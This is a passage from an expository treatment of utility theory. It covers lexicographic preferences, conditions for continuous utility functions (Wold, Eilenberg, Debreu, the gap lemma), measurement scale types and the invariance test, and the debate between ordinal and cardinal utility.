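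Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, describes all the functions in such a family at once. He begins with trades, such as giving up the bad hotel for the good one, and writes each as a formal difference between two alternatives. Adding favourable trades together gives what he calls the preference cone. The admissible utility functions are those that give no favourable trade a negative value, and together they form the dual cone. In the hotel example, the dual cone consists of every assignment of numbers that gives the good hotel at least as high a number as the bad one. Some of these assignments give the hotels equal numbers, so an admissible function needn't be a Richter-Peleg function. But when there are finitely many alternatives, the whole dual cone determines whether one alternative is at least as good as another, and one can check any comparison by solving a system of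 linear inequalities.

Aryal's treatment of infinite sets is less reliable. He argues that because every incomplete preference can be extended to a complete ranking, it has at least one utility function. If the function must respect strict preferences, the ranking of streams is a counterexample, because it has an extension but no such function. He also says that every function representing the lexicographic plane must jump, but no real-valued function represents it. The functions he proposes, αx₁ + βx₂ with α positive and β not negative, also fail. If β is positive, a large enough gain in the second coordinate outweighs a small loss in the first, and if β is zero, the second coordinate can't break ties in the first.

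### Are lexicographic preferences reasonable?

The patient would give up all comfort for an extra one-in-a-billion chance of survival. This seems hard to defend, since people routinely accept small risks for small benefits, such as when they drive across town to a restaurant. Comfort will also rarely affect her choice, because if survival chances can take any value between 0 and 1, two treatments will rarely have exactly the same chance.

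One reply is that some things should have absolute priority. A judge shouldn't convict an innocent person to save any amount of money. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls gave equal basic liberties this priority over economic gains. He also recognised that lower-ranked principles matter only if the higher-ranked ones set requirements that can be fully met.

This reply is fairly convincing when the first criterion is a yes-or-no matter, and in that case a utility function exists even though the first criterion has absolute priority. Suppose the judge considers first whether a verdict convicts an innocent person and then how much money m it saves. He can assign utility m/(1 + m) to a verdict that convicts an innocent person and 1 + m/(1 + m) to one that doesn't. Every verdict that convicts an innocent person then gets less than 1, and every other verdict gets at least 1.

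But the judge usually doesn't know for certain who is innocent. If he instead gives priority to reducing the probability of a wrongful conviction, his first criterion is continuous again, and he would spend any amount to reduce that probability by a billionth.

He or the patient might try to avoid this by ignoring small differences, but that can produce cycles. Suppose the patient ignores differences in survival of less than one percentage point, and compares these three treatments:

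| Treatment | Survival | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90.0% | 0.2 |
| B | 89.4% | 0.5 |
| C | 88.8% | 0.8 |

She prefers B to A and C to B because each switch lowers her chance of survival only slightly and makes treatment more comfortable. But she prefers A to C, because 1.2 percentage points is too much to ignore. Rounding each survival chance to the nearest whole percentage point removes the cycle, and her ranking then has a utility function, since there are only 101 possible levels of survival. But the rounding has arbitrary effects. The difference between 89.49% and 89.51% outweighs any amount of comfort, while the larger difference between 88.6% and 89.4% is ignored.

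A large but finite weight on survival avoids both the cycles and the arbitrary boundaries. If she uses one, she has to accept that enough extra comfort can be worth a slightly lower chance of survival.

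## When a utility function can be continuous

A preference ordering is continuous if, whenever x is strictly better than y, small enough changes to both leave x better. Formally, for every x, the set of alternatives at least as good as x and the set of alternatives at most as good as x are both closed. For bundles of goods, a set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. For example, the set of numbers from 0 to 1 is closed only if it includes both endpoints. The patient's lexicographic preferences are not continuous, because a tiny difference in survival can reverse her choice.

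A utility function is continuous if small changes in an alternative change its number only slightly. Inoue (2008) notes in *A utility representation theorem with weaker continuity condition* that any preference with a continuous utility function is itself continuous, but a continuous preference can also have utility functions that jump, like the one built from weights for apples and pears. The important question is therefore whether a continuous preference has at least one continuous utility function.

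A continuous utility function is useful because a small error in describing an alternative causes only a small error in its utility number, and because every non-empty compact set of alternatives has a member with the highest number. In ordinary space, a set is compact if it is closed and bounded, like the set of bundles a person can afford when every price is positive.

### When a best alternative exists

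The second advantage requires only half of the definition. A preference is upper semicontinuous if, for every x, the alternatives at least as good as x form a closed set. Every non-empty compact set then has a best alternative.

The proof uses the general definition of compactness. An open set is one whose complement is closed, and a set is compact if, whenever a family of open sets covers it, finitely many of those sets also cover it. Suppose a compact set K had no best member. Every member would then be worse than some other member y. For each y in K, the alternatives worse than y form an open set. These open sets would cover K, so finitely many of them would too, say those for y₁ to yₙ. But the best of y₁ to yₙ belongs to K, so it would have to be worse than one of the others, which is impossible.

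Suppose a driver prefers higher speeds but likes 100 km/h least of all, because drivers who reach it are fined. No speed from 0 to 100 is best for her. The speeds at least as good as 90 run from 90 up to but not including 100, so they don't form a closed set. By contrast, suppose someone is saving for a €300 bicycle and cares only whether he can afford it. His preferences are not continuous either, since he ranks all amounts below €300 equally but prefers €300 to any of them. They are upper semicontinuous, however, and every compact set of amounts has a best one.

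Preferences that are continuous along every straight line may still have no continuous utility function. Inoue ranks the points of the plane by 2x²y/(x⁴ + y²), with 0 at the origin. Along any line through the origin, the value approaches 0 near the origin. But along the curve y = x², the value is 1 everywhere except at the origin. If we subtract x² from the formula, the value on this curve becomes 1 − x², which approaches 1 near the origin. No point reaches 1, so the disc of radius 1 around the origin has no best point, even though it is compact. Inoue proves that preferences that are continuous along every straight line, on a convex set in finitely many dimensions, always have a utility function, though it cannot be continuous unless the preferences are.

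### Wold's diagonal

We can often construct a continuous utility function for bundles of goods directly. Alcantud and Mehta, in *Constructive Utility Functions on Banach spaces*, trace this method to Herman Wold's work of 1943–44. Suppose a person's preferences over bundles of apples and pears are continuous and monotone, meaning that more of both is better and more of one is never worse. To assign a utility to any bundle, we find the bundle with equal amounts of both fruits that she likes exactly as much, and use its distance from the empty bundle.

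Take 9 kilos of apples and 1 of pears. By monotonicity, (9, 1) is at least as good as (1, 1) and at most as good as (9, 9), so we can ask her to compare it with the bundle halfway between these, (5, 5). Suppose she prefers (5, 5). We then try (3, 3), which she likes less than (9, 1), and then (4, 4), which she likes equally. The distance from (0, 0) to (4, 4) is 4√2, or about 5.66. These answers fit someone who ranks bundles by the sum of the square roots of the two amounts, which gives the following utilities:

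| Bundle | Equally good bundle on the diagonal | Wold's utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | (2.25, 2.25) | 3.18 |
| (9, 1) | (4, 4) | 5.66 |
| (0, 16) | (4, 4) | 5.66 |
| (25, 0) | (6.25, 6.25) | 8.84 |
| (16, 4) | (9, 9) | 12.73 |

Continuity of preferences guarantees that some diagonal bundle is exactly as good as (9, 1). The diagonal bundles at least as good as (9, 1) form a closed set, as do those at most as good. Together these sets make up the whole diagonal, and a line cannot be divided into two non-empty closed sets with no point in common. Some diagonal bundle therefore belongs to both sets, and monotonicity ensures that there is only one. The utility function is continuous because the bundles with a utility of at least t√2 are exactly those at least as good as (t, t), which form a closed set. Likewise, the bundles with a utility of at most t√2 are exactly those at most as good as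 (t, t), which also form a closed set.

Each question halves the range, so ten questions locate the diagonal bundle to within a hundredth of a kilo. Krantz and his co-authors complained that stopping their general construction early doesn't give a useful approximation, but stopping early here gives two real bundles, one that she ranks above (9, 1) and one that she ranks below it. The utilities are still only ordinal. Measuring pears in half-kilos would move the diagonal and change the utilities without changing their order.

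Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn adapted the method in 1971 for preferences that needn't be monotone. They fixed a bundle x₀ and defined the utility of x as the distance from x₀ to the nearest bundle at least as good as x. They assumed local non-satiation, meaning that every bundle has a better one arbitrarily close to it. Without that assumption, the utility can jump even if the preferences are continuous. Suppose a person likes more sugar up to 1 kilo, is indifferent between all amounts from 1 to 2 kilos, and likes more again after that. If x₀ is zero, every amount from 1 to 2 kilos gets utility 1, because 1 kilo is the nearest amount that is at least as good. But every amount above 2 kilos gets a utility equal to its number of kilos, so the utility jumps from 1 to more than 2 just above 2 kilos.

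### The theorems of Eilenberg and Debreu

Two general theorems guarantee a continuous utility function without monotonicity. They apply to any set with a topology, which is a specification of which subsets are open, and they use three properties of the topology:

- A space is *connected* if one cannot divide it into two non-empty closed sets with no member in common. The numbers from 0 to 2 form a connected space. The numbers in [0, 1) and [2, 3] don't, because within that space each of the two pieces is closed.
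- A space is *separable* if it has a countable subset with a member in every non-empty open set. In the plane, the points with rational coordinates are such a subset.
- A space is *second-countable* if it has a countable family of open sets from which one can build every open set by taking unions. On the line, the open intervals with rational endpoints are such a family.

Every continuous preference on a connected separable space has a continuous utility function. Samuel Eilenberg proved this in 1941 for preferences without ties, according to *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences* (2018), and Debreu's 1954 version allows ties. Debreu also proved that every continuous preference on a second-countable space has a continuous utility function. Sertel (1971), in *Order, Topology and Preference*, cites these two theorems as Theorems I and II of Debreu's 1954 article.

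Neither theorem's condition implies the other. The set [0, 1) ∪ [2, 3] is second-countable but not connected. The Niemytzki plane, a half-plane with an unusual topology along its edge, is connected and separable but not second-countable. Herden and Pallack (2000) mention it in *Useful topologies and separable systems* as evidence that second-countability is not necessary.

*Existence of an Order-Preserving Function on Normally Preordered Spaces* (Mehta, 1986) proves the connected case by first showing that the preference is order-separable. Let x be strictly better than y. The alternatives at least as good as x and those at most as good as y form two disjoint, non-empty closed sets. Because the space is connected, these two sets cannot cover it, so some alternative lies strictly between x and y. The set of all such alternatives is open, since it is what remains after removing the two closed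 sets. It therefore contains a member of the countable dense subset Z, so Z is order-dense and a utility function exists.

We can make it continuous with the halfway rule we used for the odd-and-even ordering. If all alternatives tie, a constant function works. Otherwise, we remove any best or worst alternatives from Z and number the rest. Between any two remaining members at different levels there is always another, and each has one above it and one below it, so the rule eventually fills the middle of every interval and uses all the fractions 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and so on. Let u(x) be the smallest number that is at least as large as the numbers of all remaining members no better than x, or 0 if there are none.

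If u(x) is greater than some number r, one of these fractions lies between r and u(x), and the member of Z with that fraction is worse than x. So the alternatives with utility above r are those better than at least one member of Z whose fraction is above r. Because preferences are continuous, the alternatives better than any given member of Z form an open set, and a union of open sets is open, so the alternatives with utility above r also form an open set. The same argument works for utilities below r, so u is continuous. Unlike the function built from weights, u leaves no gaps and so has no jumps.

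Neither connectedness nor separability can simply be dropped from the first theorem. The patient's treatments with only two levels of comfort show why connectedness is needed. In the order topology, which has only the open sets needed to make her preferences continuous, these treatments form a separable space, because those with rational survival chances are a countable dense subset. But the space is not connected, and her ranking has no utility function.

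### Half-open gaps

If a space is not connected, its utilities may have gaps, and some gaps prevent continuity. Suppose the alternatives are holidays of 0 to 2 weeks, longer is better, and a utility function gives x to a holiday of x weeks if x is less than 1 and x + 1 otherwise. This preference is easy to represent continuously, but the utilities in use are [0, 1) together with [2, 3], which leaves [1, 2) unused. Subtracting 1 from every utility in the upper piece removes the gap:

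| Weeks | Original utility | After re-spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |

The gap [1, 2) is half-open because it contains the endpoint 1 but not 2. As the length of a holiday approaches a week from below, its utility stays below 1, but a full week has utility 2.

If a preference is continuous, a gap in its utility values between [0, 1] and [2, 3] causes no discontinuity. The alternatives with utility at most 1 and those with utility at least 2 each form a closed set, so no sequence in one set can converge to a member of the other. A gap is also harmless if neither endpoint is the utility of any alternative, because both sets are then open. The only gaps that need removing are half-open ones, where exactly one endpoint is the utility of some alternative.

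A continuous preference that has any utility function also has a continuous one. This follows from Debreu's gap lemma of 1964, under which every set of real numbers has a strictly increasing transformation that leaves no half-open gaps.

With finitely many half-open gaps, we can close them by sliding the pieces together, but this may fail with infinitely many. Suppose the alternatives are the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, and larger is better. We write each number in binary without an endless run of ones, and define its utility by replacing the place values 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... with 1/3, 1/9, 1/27, .... The number 1/2 then gets utility 1/3, while numbers just below 1/2 get utilities just below 1/6, so there is a half-open gap of length 1/6. There are also two gaps of length 1/18, four of length 1/54 and so on. All the utilities lie between 0 and 1/2, and the gaps have total length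 1/2, so sliding the pieces together would move every utility to 0. To get a continuous utility function, we must also stretch the pieces, for example by restoring the original place values.

*A simple proof of Debreu's Gap Lemma* (2010) gives a short proof based on the textbook method for numbering a countable ordered set. The halfway rule shows why such a method can work. We first choose a countable subset of the utilities that includes the least and greatest, if they exist, every gap endpoint that is itself one of the utilities, and enough others to approximate the rest. We then renumber this subset by the halfway rule and fill in the rest as before. If infinitely many utilities rise towards another with no largest among them, the rule puts each new highest one halfway between the previous highest and the number above. The distance halves each time, so no half-open gap remains.

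The second-countable theorem can now be proved by counting the steps in the ranking. A step is a pair of alternatives x and y such that x is better than y and nothing lies between them. The alternatives worse than x form an open set containing y, so one of the countably many basic open sets contains y and lies entirely below x. Different steps have different basic sets, so there are only countably many steps, counting tied alternatives as one. The endpoints of the steps and a countable dense subset together make the preference order-separable. The preference therefore has a utility function, and by the gap lemma that function can be chosen to be continuous. Mehta proves the theorem without the lemma, by filling each step with a copy of an interval and working in the larger space.

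### The error in the 1954 proof

Debreu's 1954 article contained a faulty proof, which he repaired in 1964 with the gap lemma. Accounts differ on which result was affected, but it was probably Theorem II, on second-countable spaces, because Theorem I doesn't need the lemma. On a connected space, the utilities can fill an interval. On a second-countable space, there may be infinitely many gaps in the range of utilities, and an arbitrary utility function may leave some of them half-open.

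The disagreement may arise partly because the same difficulty occurs even with countably many alternatives. If holidays can only last a rational number of weeks, the utility function above still jumps at one week. *Debreu's Gap Theorem* (Beardon, 1992) states more generally that the lemma is needed for Debreu's result on utility functions that are continuous in the order topology, which also covers countable sets. In every case the theorem was true, and the problem was in the proof of continuity.

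Re-spacing is harder if the numbers must also preserve a threshold. The preferences of the traveller who ignores price differences of up to €10 form a semiorder, in which one alternative is better only if its number is larger by more than a fixed amount. Sliding two pieces together could move a pair of numbers from outside the threshold to within it. In *A Debreu's Open Gap Lemma for semiorders*, Estevez (2020) proves a version of the lemma for bounded semiorders that keeps the threshold constant.

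### Spaces that are too large

A metric space is a set with a distance between any two members. Every continuous preference on such a space has a utility function if and only if the space is separable. Separability is necessary because, as Estevez Toranzo and Hervés-Beloso (1995) showed in *On the existence of continuous preference orderings without utility representations*, every non-separable metric space has a continuous preference with no utility function, continuous or not.

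Arias de Reyna, Estevez Toranzo and Herves Beloso (1993), in *On Non Representable Preferences*, give a proof that uses the uncountable ladder of job grades from the previous section. They fill the step between each grade and the next with a copy of the interval from 0 to 1 to form the long line. For some positive distance c, a non-separable metric space contains uncountably many points that are at least 3c apart, so the balls of radius c around them don't overlap. The proof assigns a different grade to each ball. An alternative's position on the long line rises continuously from 0 at the edge of a ball to the assigned grade at its centre, and is 0 outside the balls. Alternatives with higher positions are preferred.

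This preference is continuous, but for any countable set of alternatives, some alternative is better than all of them. A preference with a utility function cannot have this property, because countably many alternatives are enough to reach or approach its highest utility. The long line is connected, so it also shows that the first theorem needs separability.

Non-separable spaces arise in economics, for instance when each alternative is an infinite stream of wellbeing levels between 0 and 1, one for each generation. If the distance between two streams is the least upper bound of the differences in wellbeing across generations, then any two different streams of zeros and ones are 1 apart. There are uncountably many such streams, so the space is not separable, and some continuous preferences over it have no utility function.

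A continuous preference over streams still has a continuous utility function if it satisfies strong Pareto, a monotonicity condition. Wold's argument then works with constant streams as the diagonal. Every stream ties with exactly one constant stream, and the level of that constant stream serves as the utility. A ranking of streams that satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity therefore cannot be continuous for this distance, since it would then have a utility function, contrary to Basu and Mitra's theorem.

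Outside metric spaces, neither separability nor second-countability is always necessary. Bosi and Zuanon point out in *Topologies for the continuous representability of every nontotal weakly continuous preorder* that any topology on a countable set, even one that is not second-countable, guarantees a continuous utility function for every continuous preference. Arias de Reyna and his co-authors cite a result of Paulo Monteiro for spaces in which a continuous path joins any two points. In these spaces, a continuous preference has a utility function exactly when some countable set of alternatives includes, for every alternative, one at least as good and one at most as good.

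### Which alternatives count as close

Bosi and Zuanon note that a preference on a topological space is continuous exactly when the space's topology includes every open set of the preference's order topology. Adding open sets to the space's topology therefore makes more preferences continuous, but it can make the space non-separable, so that some of these preferences have no utility function.

The patient's ranking of the full square shows that a continuous ranking can lack a utility function if the topology is unsuitable. The ranking is continuous if we set the distance between any two different treatments to 1, because every set is then closed. It is also continuous in its own order topology, but a lexicographic ranking still has no utility function in that topology, as *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024) observes for the whole plane.

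The choice of topology also determines whether a given utility function is continuous. Suppose a timber yard sells planks of every length below 1 metre and every length from 2 to 3 metres, and a customer prefers longer planks. With ordinary distance, length is a continuous utility, because no plank under 1 metre is close to one of 2 metres. In the order topology, the 2-metre plank is the limit of the shorter planks, because the yard sells no lengths from 1 metre up to 2 metres. Length is then discontinuous at the 2-metre plank, but subtracting 1 from the lengths of 2 metres or more gives a continuous utility.

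## Which statements about utility numbers are meaningful

Many utility functions represent the same ranking, so a claim about utilities may describe a person's preferences or only the numbers someone happened to pick. To tell which, we need to know exactly which utility functions represent the same ranking.

Suppose u is a utility function for an ordering. Another function w represents the same ordering exactly when there is a strictly increasing function f, defined on the values that u takes, such that w(x) = f(u(x)) for every alternative x.

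We have already seen that applying a strictly increasing function preserves the ordering. For the converse, suppose u and w both represent the ordering, and let f send each value u(x) to w(x). This gives f exactly one value at each point, because alternatives with equal u values tie, and tied alternatives have equal w values. If u(x) is greater than u(y), then x is strictly better than y, so w(x) is greater than w(y). Hence f is strictly increasing. Swapping u and w in the argument shows that u is also a strictly increasing transformation of w.

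The function f can jump, as it does when u is the total weight of apples and pears and w is the function built earlier from a list of rational bundles. If u and w are continuous and the alternatives form a connected space, f must be continuous, because the values of w then fill an interval and a jump in f would leave a gap in them. Even a continuous f can stretch some differences in utility and shrink others.

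### Scale types and the invariance test

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its 19 members still disagreed in their final report of 1940, which used a scale of loudness as its test case. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, one of that scale's inventors, replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that the members really disagreed about what "measurement" means. He counted any assignment of numerals to things by a rule as measurement, and classified scales by which changes to the numbers leave them fit for their purpose.

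| Scale | Changes that leave it equally good | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any relabelling that keeps different labels different | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing transformation | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Length |

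Ordinal utility belongs in the second row and cardinal utility in the third.

Stevens asked which statistics suit which data. Patrick Suppes gave a test for numerical claims in general in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic* (1959). A claim is empirically meaningful only if its truth or falsity stays the same under the appropriate transformations. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" fails, because 20°C is twice 10°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68°F and 50°F, and 68 is not twice 50. "The temperature rose twice as much this morning as this afternoon" passes, because changing the scale multiplies both rises by the same number.

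The history *A Hundred Years of Numbers* defines an admissible transformation as one that turns a correct representation into another correct one, and traces this standard term to *Basic Measurement Theory* by Suppes and Zinnes (1963). The textbook by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky pairs its representation theorems with uniqueness theorems, which identify the admissible transformations. For a utility function that only has to reproduce a ranking, these are the strictly increasing transformations.

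A meaningful claim can be false, as the measurement wiki Open Measure points out. For our traveller, "Camping has a higher utility than Kyoto" is false whichever numbers we use, and that consistency makes it meaningful.

### Which claims pass

The table applies the test to common claims about utility. A "no" means that some admissible change of numbers can make a true claim of that kind false.

| Claim | Meaningful for ordinal utility? | Meaningful for cardinal utility? |
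|---|---|---|
| Kyoto has a higher utility than Lisbon | Yes | Yes |
| Kyoto has twice the utility of Lisbon | No | No |
| Going from camping to Lisbon is a bigger gain than going from Lisbon to Kyoto | No | Yes |
| One group of holidays has a higher average utility than another | No | Yes |
| One group of three holidays has a higher median utility than another | Yes | Yes |
| Each extra kilo of apples adds less utility than the one before | No | Yes |
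| Her marginal rate of substitution of pears for apples is 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Her utility function is concave | No | Yes |
| Her utility function is quasi-concave | Yes | Yes |

Relabeling utilities can reverse a comparison of averages even when it preserves their order. Suppose camping, Lisbon and Kyoto have utilities 1, 2 and 4, and there are two plans for the next two years. The first plan, Lisbon twice, averages 2. The second, camping one year and Kyoto the other, averages 2.5. If 1, 2 and 4 are relabeled as 1, 10 and 11, the first plan averages 10 and the second only 6.

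Both numberings correctly represent her ranking of single holidays, so we can't tell from that ranking which plan is better, just as we couldn't tell from the ranking of days which of the cleaning robot's policies was better. Some comparisons of averages hold for every numbering that represents her ranking. Lisbon and Kyoto always average more than camping and Kyoto, because the plans differ in only one holiday and she prefers Lisbon to camping.

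A median is safer than an average because, as Stevens notes, the middle item of a distribution stays in the middle under every order-preserving transformation. But a group with an even number of members has no single middle item, and the usual convention is to average the middle two. The median of a two-year plan is therefore the same as its average, so the comparison of medians reverses too.

Stevens thought averaging ordinal data was improper in principle, but he accepted that it often gave psychologists useful results, with errors that depended on how unequal the steps on the scale were. This defense is harder to use for ordinal utility, because steps can be unequal only if they have real sizes, and ordinalists deny that they do.

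Diminishing marginal utility is meaningless for a similar reason. Take the person who ranks bundles by the sum of the square roots of apples and pears, and suppose she has no pears. The first three kilos of apples add about 1, 0.41 and 0.32 to the sum. If we raise the sum to the fourth power, the ranking stays the same, but the same three kilos now add 1, 3 and 5.

Her marginal rate of substitution, by contrast, is a fact about trades. It is the number of kilos of pears she could give up per extra kilo of apples, for very small amounts, and be no better or worse off. It equals the marginal utility of apples divided by that of pears. At 1 kilo of apples and 4 of pears, the square-root formula gives marginal utilities of 1/2 and 1/4, so the rate is 2. Raising the formula to the fourth power gives 54 and 27, so the rate is still 2. The transformation multiplies both marginal utilities by its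 own slope, which is 108 at this point, and the 108 cancels in the division.

A utility function is concave if the utility of a mixture of two bundles is always at least the corresponding weighted average of their utilities. Concavity is not meaningful for ordinal utility, because two functions can rank bundles identically and differ in whether they are concave. For example, the square root of the number of kilos of apples and its fourth power, which is the square of the number of kilos, give the same ranking. An equal mixture of 0 and 2 kilos has a utility of 1 under both functions, which is above the average of 0.71 for the square root but below the average of 2 for the square. Quasi-concavity requires only that a mixture be at least as good as the worse of the two bundles, so it depends on the ranking alone.

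The claim that a ranking has *at least one* concave utility function is also meaningful, because it concerns all the numberings together. It is stronger than quasi-concavity, as the earlier example shows of the person who likes more sugar up to 1 kilo, is indifferent between 1 and 2 kilos, and likes more again above 2. Her preferences are quasi-concave, but no numbering of them is concave. Every numbering gives 2 kilos the same utility as 1 kilo and gives 3 kilos more, so the utility of 2 kilos, the halfway mixture, is below the average of the other two.

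### Objections to the scale types

*Measurement and statistics* (1965) attributes much of the criticism Stevens received to his unclear statement of his rule, which is easy to read as forbidding people to calculate averages from ordinal data. It restates the rule in terms of quantities that have the same value for every correct numbering. Read literally, that would exclude even average temperatures, since the same temperature is 15 in Celsius and 59 in Fahrenheit. The comparison "June was warmer on average than May" holds on both scales. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) states the principle in terms of legitimate representations. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so one should use only statistics that are invariant between them.

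Stevens didn't apply invariance consistently. He reserved rank-order correlation, which compares two rankings of the same items, for interval scales because he thought it assumed equal steps between successive ranks. But a strictly increasing transformation leaves every rank unchanged, so the coefficient is invariant even if one doubts that the step from first to second matters as much as the step from ninth to tenth.

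Velleman and Wilkinson make a more sweeping objection in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*: designers of statistical software use the scale types to guide analysis without addressing the classical criticisms or decades of progress in data analysis. This is a good reason not to let a label on a column of data decide what one may calculate. The objection has less force against utility theory, where the scale type follows from a theorem about what the numbers represent, which survey scores rarely have.

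### The ordinalist argument

Ordinalists conclude that utility differences are meaningless. Their argument has two premises:

1. A person's choices reveal only how she ranks the alternatives.
2. If a claim is true for some numberings that fit her choices and false for others, it carries no information about her.

Claims about the size of utility differences vary in this way, so by the second premise they carry no information about her.

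Murray Rothbard defends a strict version of this view in *III. Utility Theory*, an essay published by the Mises Institute. He argues that choice can demonstrate only that someone prefers one alternative to another. He also argues that psychological magnitudes cannot be measured because they have no objective unit that one could lay out and count. This second argument is weak because, as Stevens pointed out, measurement doesn't require physical addition. We measure temperature, for example, without physically adding degrees together.

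The first premise also needs support, because someone may have preferences that her choices don't reveal. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, separate three claims that ordinalists usually treat as one: that utility merely represents preferences, that preferences merely rank options, and that choices are merely evidence of that ranking. The first claim alone doesn't make utility ordinal, because a person's preferences may include comparisons such as "I prefer Lisbon to camping more than I prefer Kyoto to Lisbon", and a utility function can represent those too.

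Pareto accepted that a consumer might know which of two changes would satisfy him more, but he thought such comparisons too imprecise for science. Oskar Lange took up the idea in 1934 and tried to derive cardinal utility from it. His proof was unsound, but in 1936 the mathematician Franz Alt supplied axioms that do imply cardinal utility. R. G. D. Allen, Hicks's co-author, replied to Lange in 1935 that no act of choice could express these comparisons and that one could support them only by introspection or by asking people.

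That is still a kind of evidence, and excluding it requires a reason. Imprecision isn't a sufficient reason, since people's rankings are also imprecise, as the weekend questionnaire showed. According to Baccelli and Mongin, Suppes preferred choices to introspection because choices allow more secure measurement, but he saw nothing wrong with using introspection where choices weren't available.

He also thought choices could reveal more than Allen allowed. In 1955 he and Muriel Winet imagined a housewife with a toaster and a floor waxer, who can trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice is supposed to show which trade is the bigger improvement. Similarly, suppose the traveller has one voucher for camping and one for Lisbon, and can upgrade either the first to Lisbon or the second to Kyoto. If she upgrades the camping voucher, we might conclude that the step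 from camping to Lisbon is larger, so 1, 10 and 11 fit her preferences and 1, 2 and 4 don't.

But the upgrades leave her with either two Lisbon holidays or a camping trip and a week in Kyoto, the two plans we compared above. She might reject the first plan only because a second week in Lisbon would bore her. Her choice measures the two steps only if the value of one holiday doesn't depend on the other. Baccelli and Mongin find a similar difficulty when money measures the improvement, and think direct trades can avoid it. This seems too optimistic for goods that people use together or tire of.

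How often a person chooses one thing over another is less promising evidence about utility differences. Leonard Savage described a boy who can hardly decide between a pony and a plain bicycle, or between the pony and a fancy bicycle. He slightly favours the pony in the first case and the fancy bicycle in the second, yet he takes the fancy bicycle over the plain one without hesitation. If hesitation showed a small difference in utility, two small differences would have to add up to a large one. Choices between lotteries can fix utility differences under further axioms, but Baccelli and Mongin argue that these differences describe attitudes to risk rather than strength of preference.

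So the first premise is true only in a narrow sense. Each choice reveals only an order, but it is an order of the options the person is choosing between. Choices between pairs of holidays, or between lotteries, can restrict the utility numbers for single holidays in ways that choices between single holidays cannot.

### Invariance depends on the form of representation

The second premise has a different problem. Suppose the traveller reports that going from camping to Lisbon is a bigger improvement than going from Lisbon to Kyoto, and compare two ways of recording this:

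| Holiday | u | 2ᵘ |
|---|---|---|
| Camping | 0 | 1 |
| Lisbon | 2 | 4 |
| Kyoto | 3 | 8 |

The bigger improvement has the bigger difference in the first column (2 against 1). In the second column it has the bigger ratio (4 against 2) but the smaller difference (3 against 4). Both columns record the same ranking and the same report of which improvement is bigger, so "the difference in utility is bigger" is meaningful only once we have agreed to represent improvements by differences. Baccelli and Mongin call utility *relatively cardinal* when it is fixed up to the choice of zero and unit, but only within a given form of representation. They think none of the theorems about choice or preference differences can provide more than this.

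The second premise would rule out too much if we applied it without fixing a form. For example, we could label a rod of n metres with the number 2ⁿ, so that laying rods end to end corresponds to multiplying their labels. A rod twice as long as another would then have the square of the other's label, not double it. We still treat "twice as long" as meaningful because we use the form in which laying rods end to end corresponds to adding their labels.

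An ordinalist can accept this and reply that a bare ranking of holidays gives us no reason to choose a form that includes differences, because nothing in the ranking corresponds to them. I think this is right for a bare ranking, but it means that the second premise gives the argument little support without the first.

### Between ordinal and cardinal

Even a complete ranking of utility differences may not make utility cardinal. Suppose camping, Lisbon and Kyoto have utilities 0, 1 and 2.5, and replace the 2.5 with 5. The step from Lisbon to Kyoto is still larger than the step from camping to Lisbon, and every other comparison of differences also stays the same. But the ratio of the two steps changes from 1.5 to 4, and the average utility of two camping trips and a week in Kyoto goes from below that of three weeks in Lisbon to above it. So if only the ranking of differences is given, comparisons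 of differences are meaningful but comparisons of averages are not, although both are meaningful for cardinal utility.

In the 1930s there was confusion about whether being able to compare differences in utility makes utility cardinal. Basu (1982), in *Determinateness of the Utility Function*, showed that it doesn't in general, but does if the utility function is continuous and the alternatives form a connected space. Basu thinks the economists of the thirties reached the stronger conclusion because they implicitly assumed an unrestricted domain. Lahiri (1999), in *A Theorem in Utility Theory Revisited*, gives a simple proof for the case in which the utilities fill an interval. Comparing differences among only three holidays isn't enough to make utility cardinal. If there is a continuum of holidays whose utilities fill an interval, there is always one exactly halfway in utility between two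 others, and comparisons with these midpoints fix the utility function up to the choice of zero and unit.

Mandler (2006), in *Cardinality versus Ordinality*, starts from sets of utility functions and orders assumptions by how much measurement they require. Concavity falls between ordinal and cardinal utility on this scale. Suppose we know only that someone prefers more apples to fewer and that her utility is concave. Her utility for x kilos could be x or √x, among many others. Under every such function, the second kilo adds no more utility than the first. But whether the first kilo adds more than the next two together depends on the function, since √x gives 1 against 0.73 and x gives 1 against 2. So a weak form of diminishing marginal utility is meaningful here, but most comparisons of gains are not. We still need evidence beyond her ranking to justify excluding convex functions such as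 x².

### Does utility refer to anything?

Suppes and Hicks viewed utility as only a way of writing down preferences. Fishburn also starts from preference as an undefined basic notion, then looks for numbers that preserve it. Jevons instead thought of utility as a quantity, such as satisfaction, and of preferences as evidence of it. Maurice Allais likewise defended a psychological cardinal utility well into the twentieth century.

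The two views differ over a traveller who prefers Kyoto but would enjoy Lisbon more. If utility represents her preferences, Kyoto has the higher utility by definition, so its higher utility doesn't explain why she chose it. If utility is enjoyment, Lisbon has the higher utility and she made a mistake in choosing Kyoto. Both uses of the word are coherent, but a representation theorem supports only the first, because it derives the numbers from the preferences.

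The first view doesn't imply that utility is ordinal, and the second doesn't imply that it is cardinal, though people often assume both. Suppes regarded utility as a mere representation but still wanted it to represent strength of preference. Conversely, a real property can have a merely ordinal scale. Minerals really differ in hardness, but a scratch test shows only which of two is harder. So satisfaction may have intensity even though a ranking doesn't fix the size of utility differences. If the traveller always preferred whatever satisfied her more, the amounts of satisfaction would be one of her utility functions, but you couldn't tell which one from her ranking.

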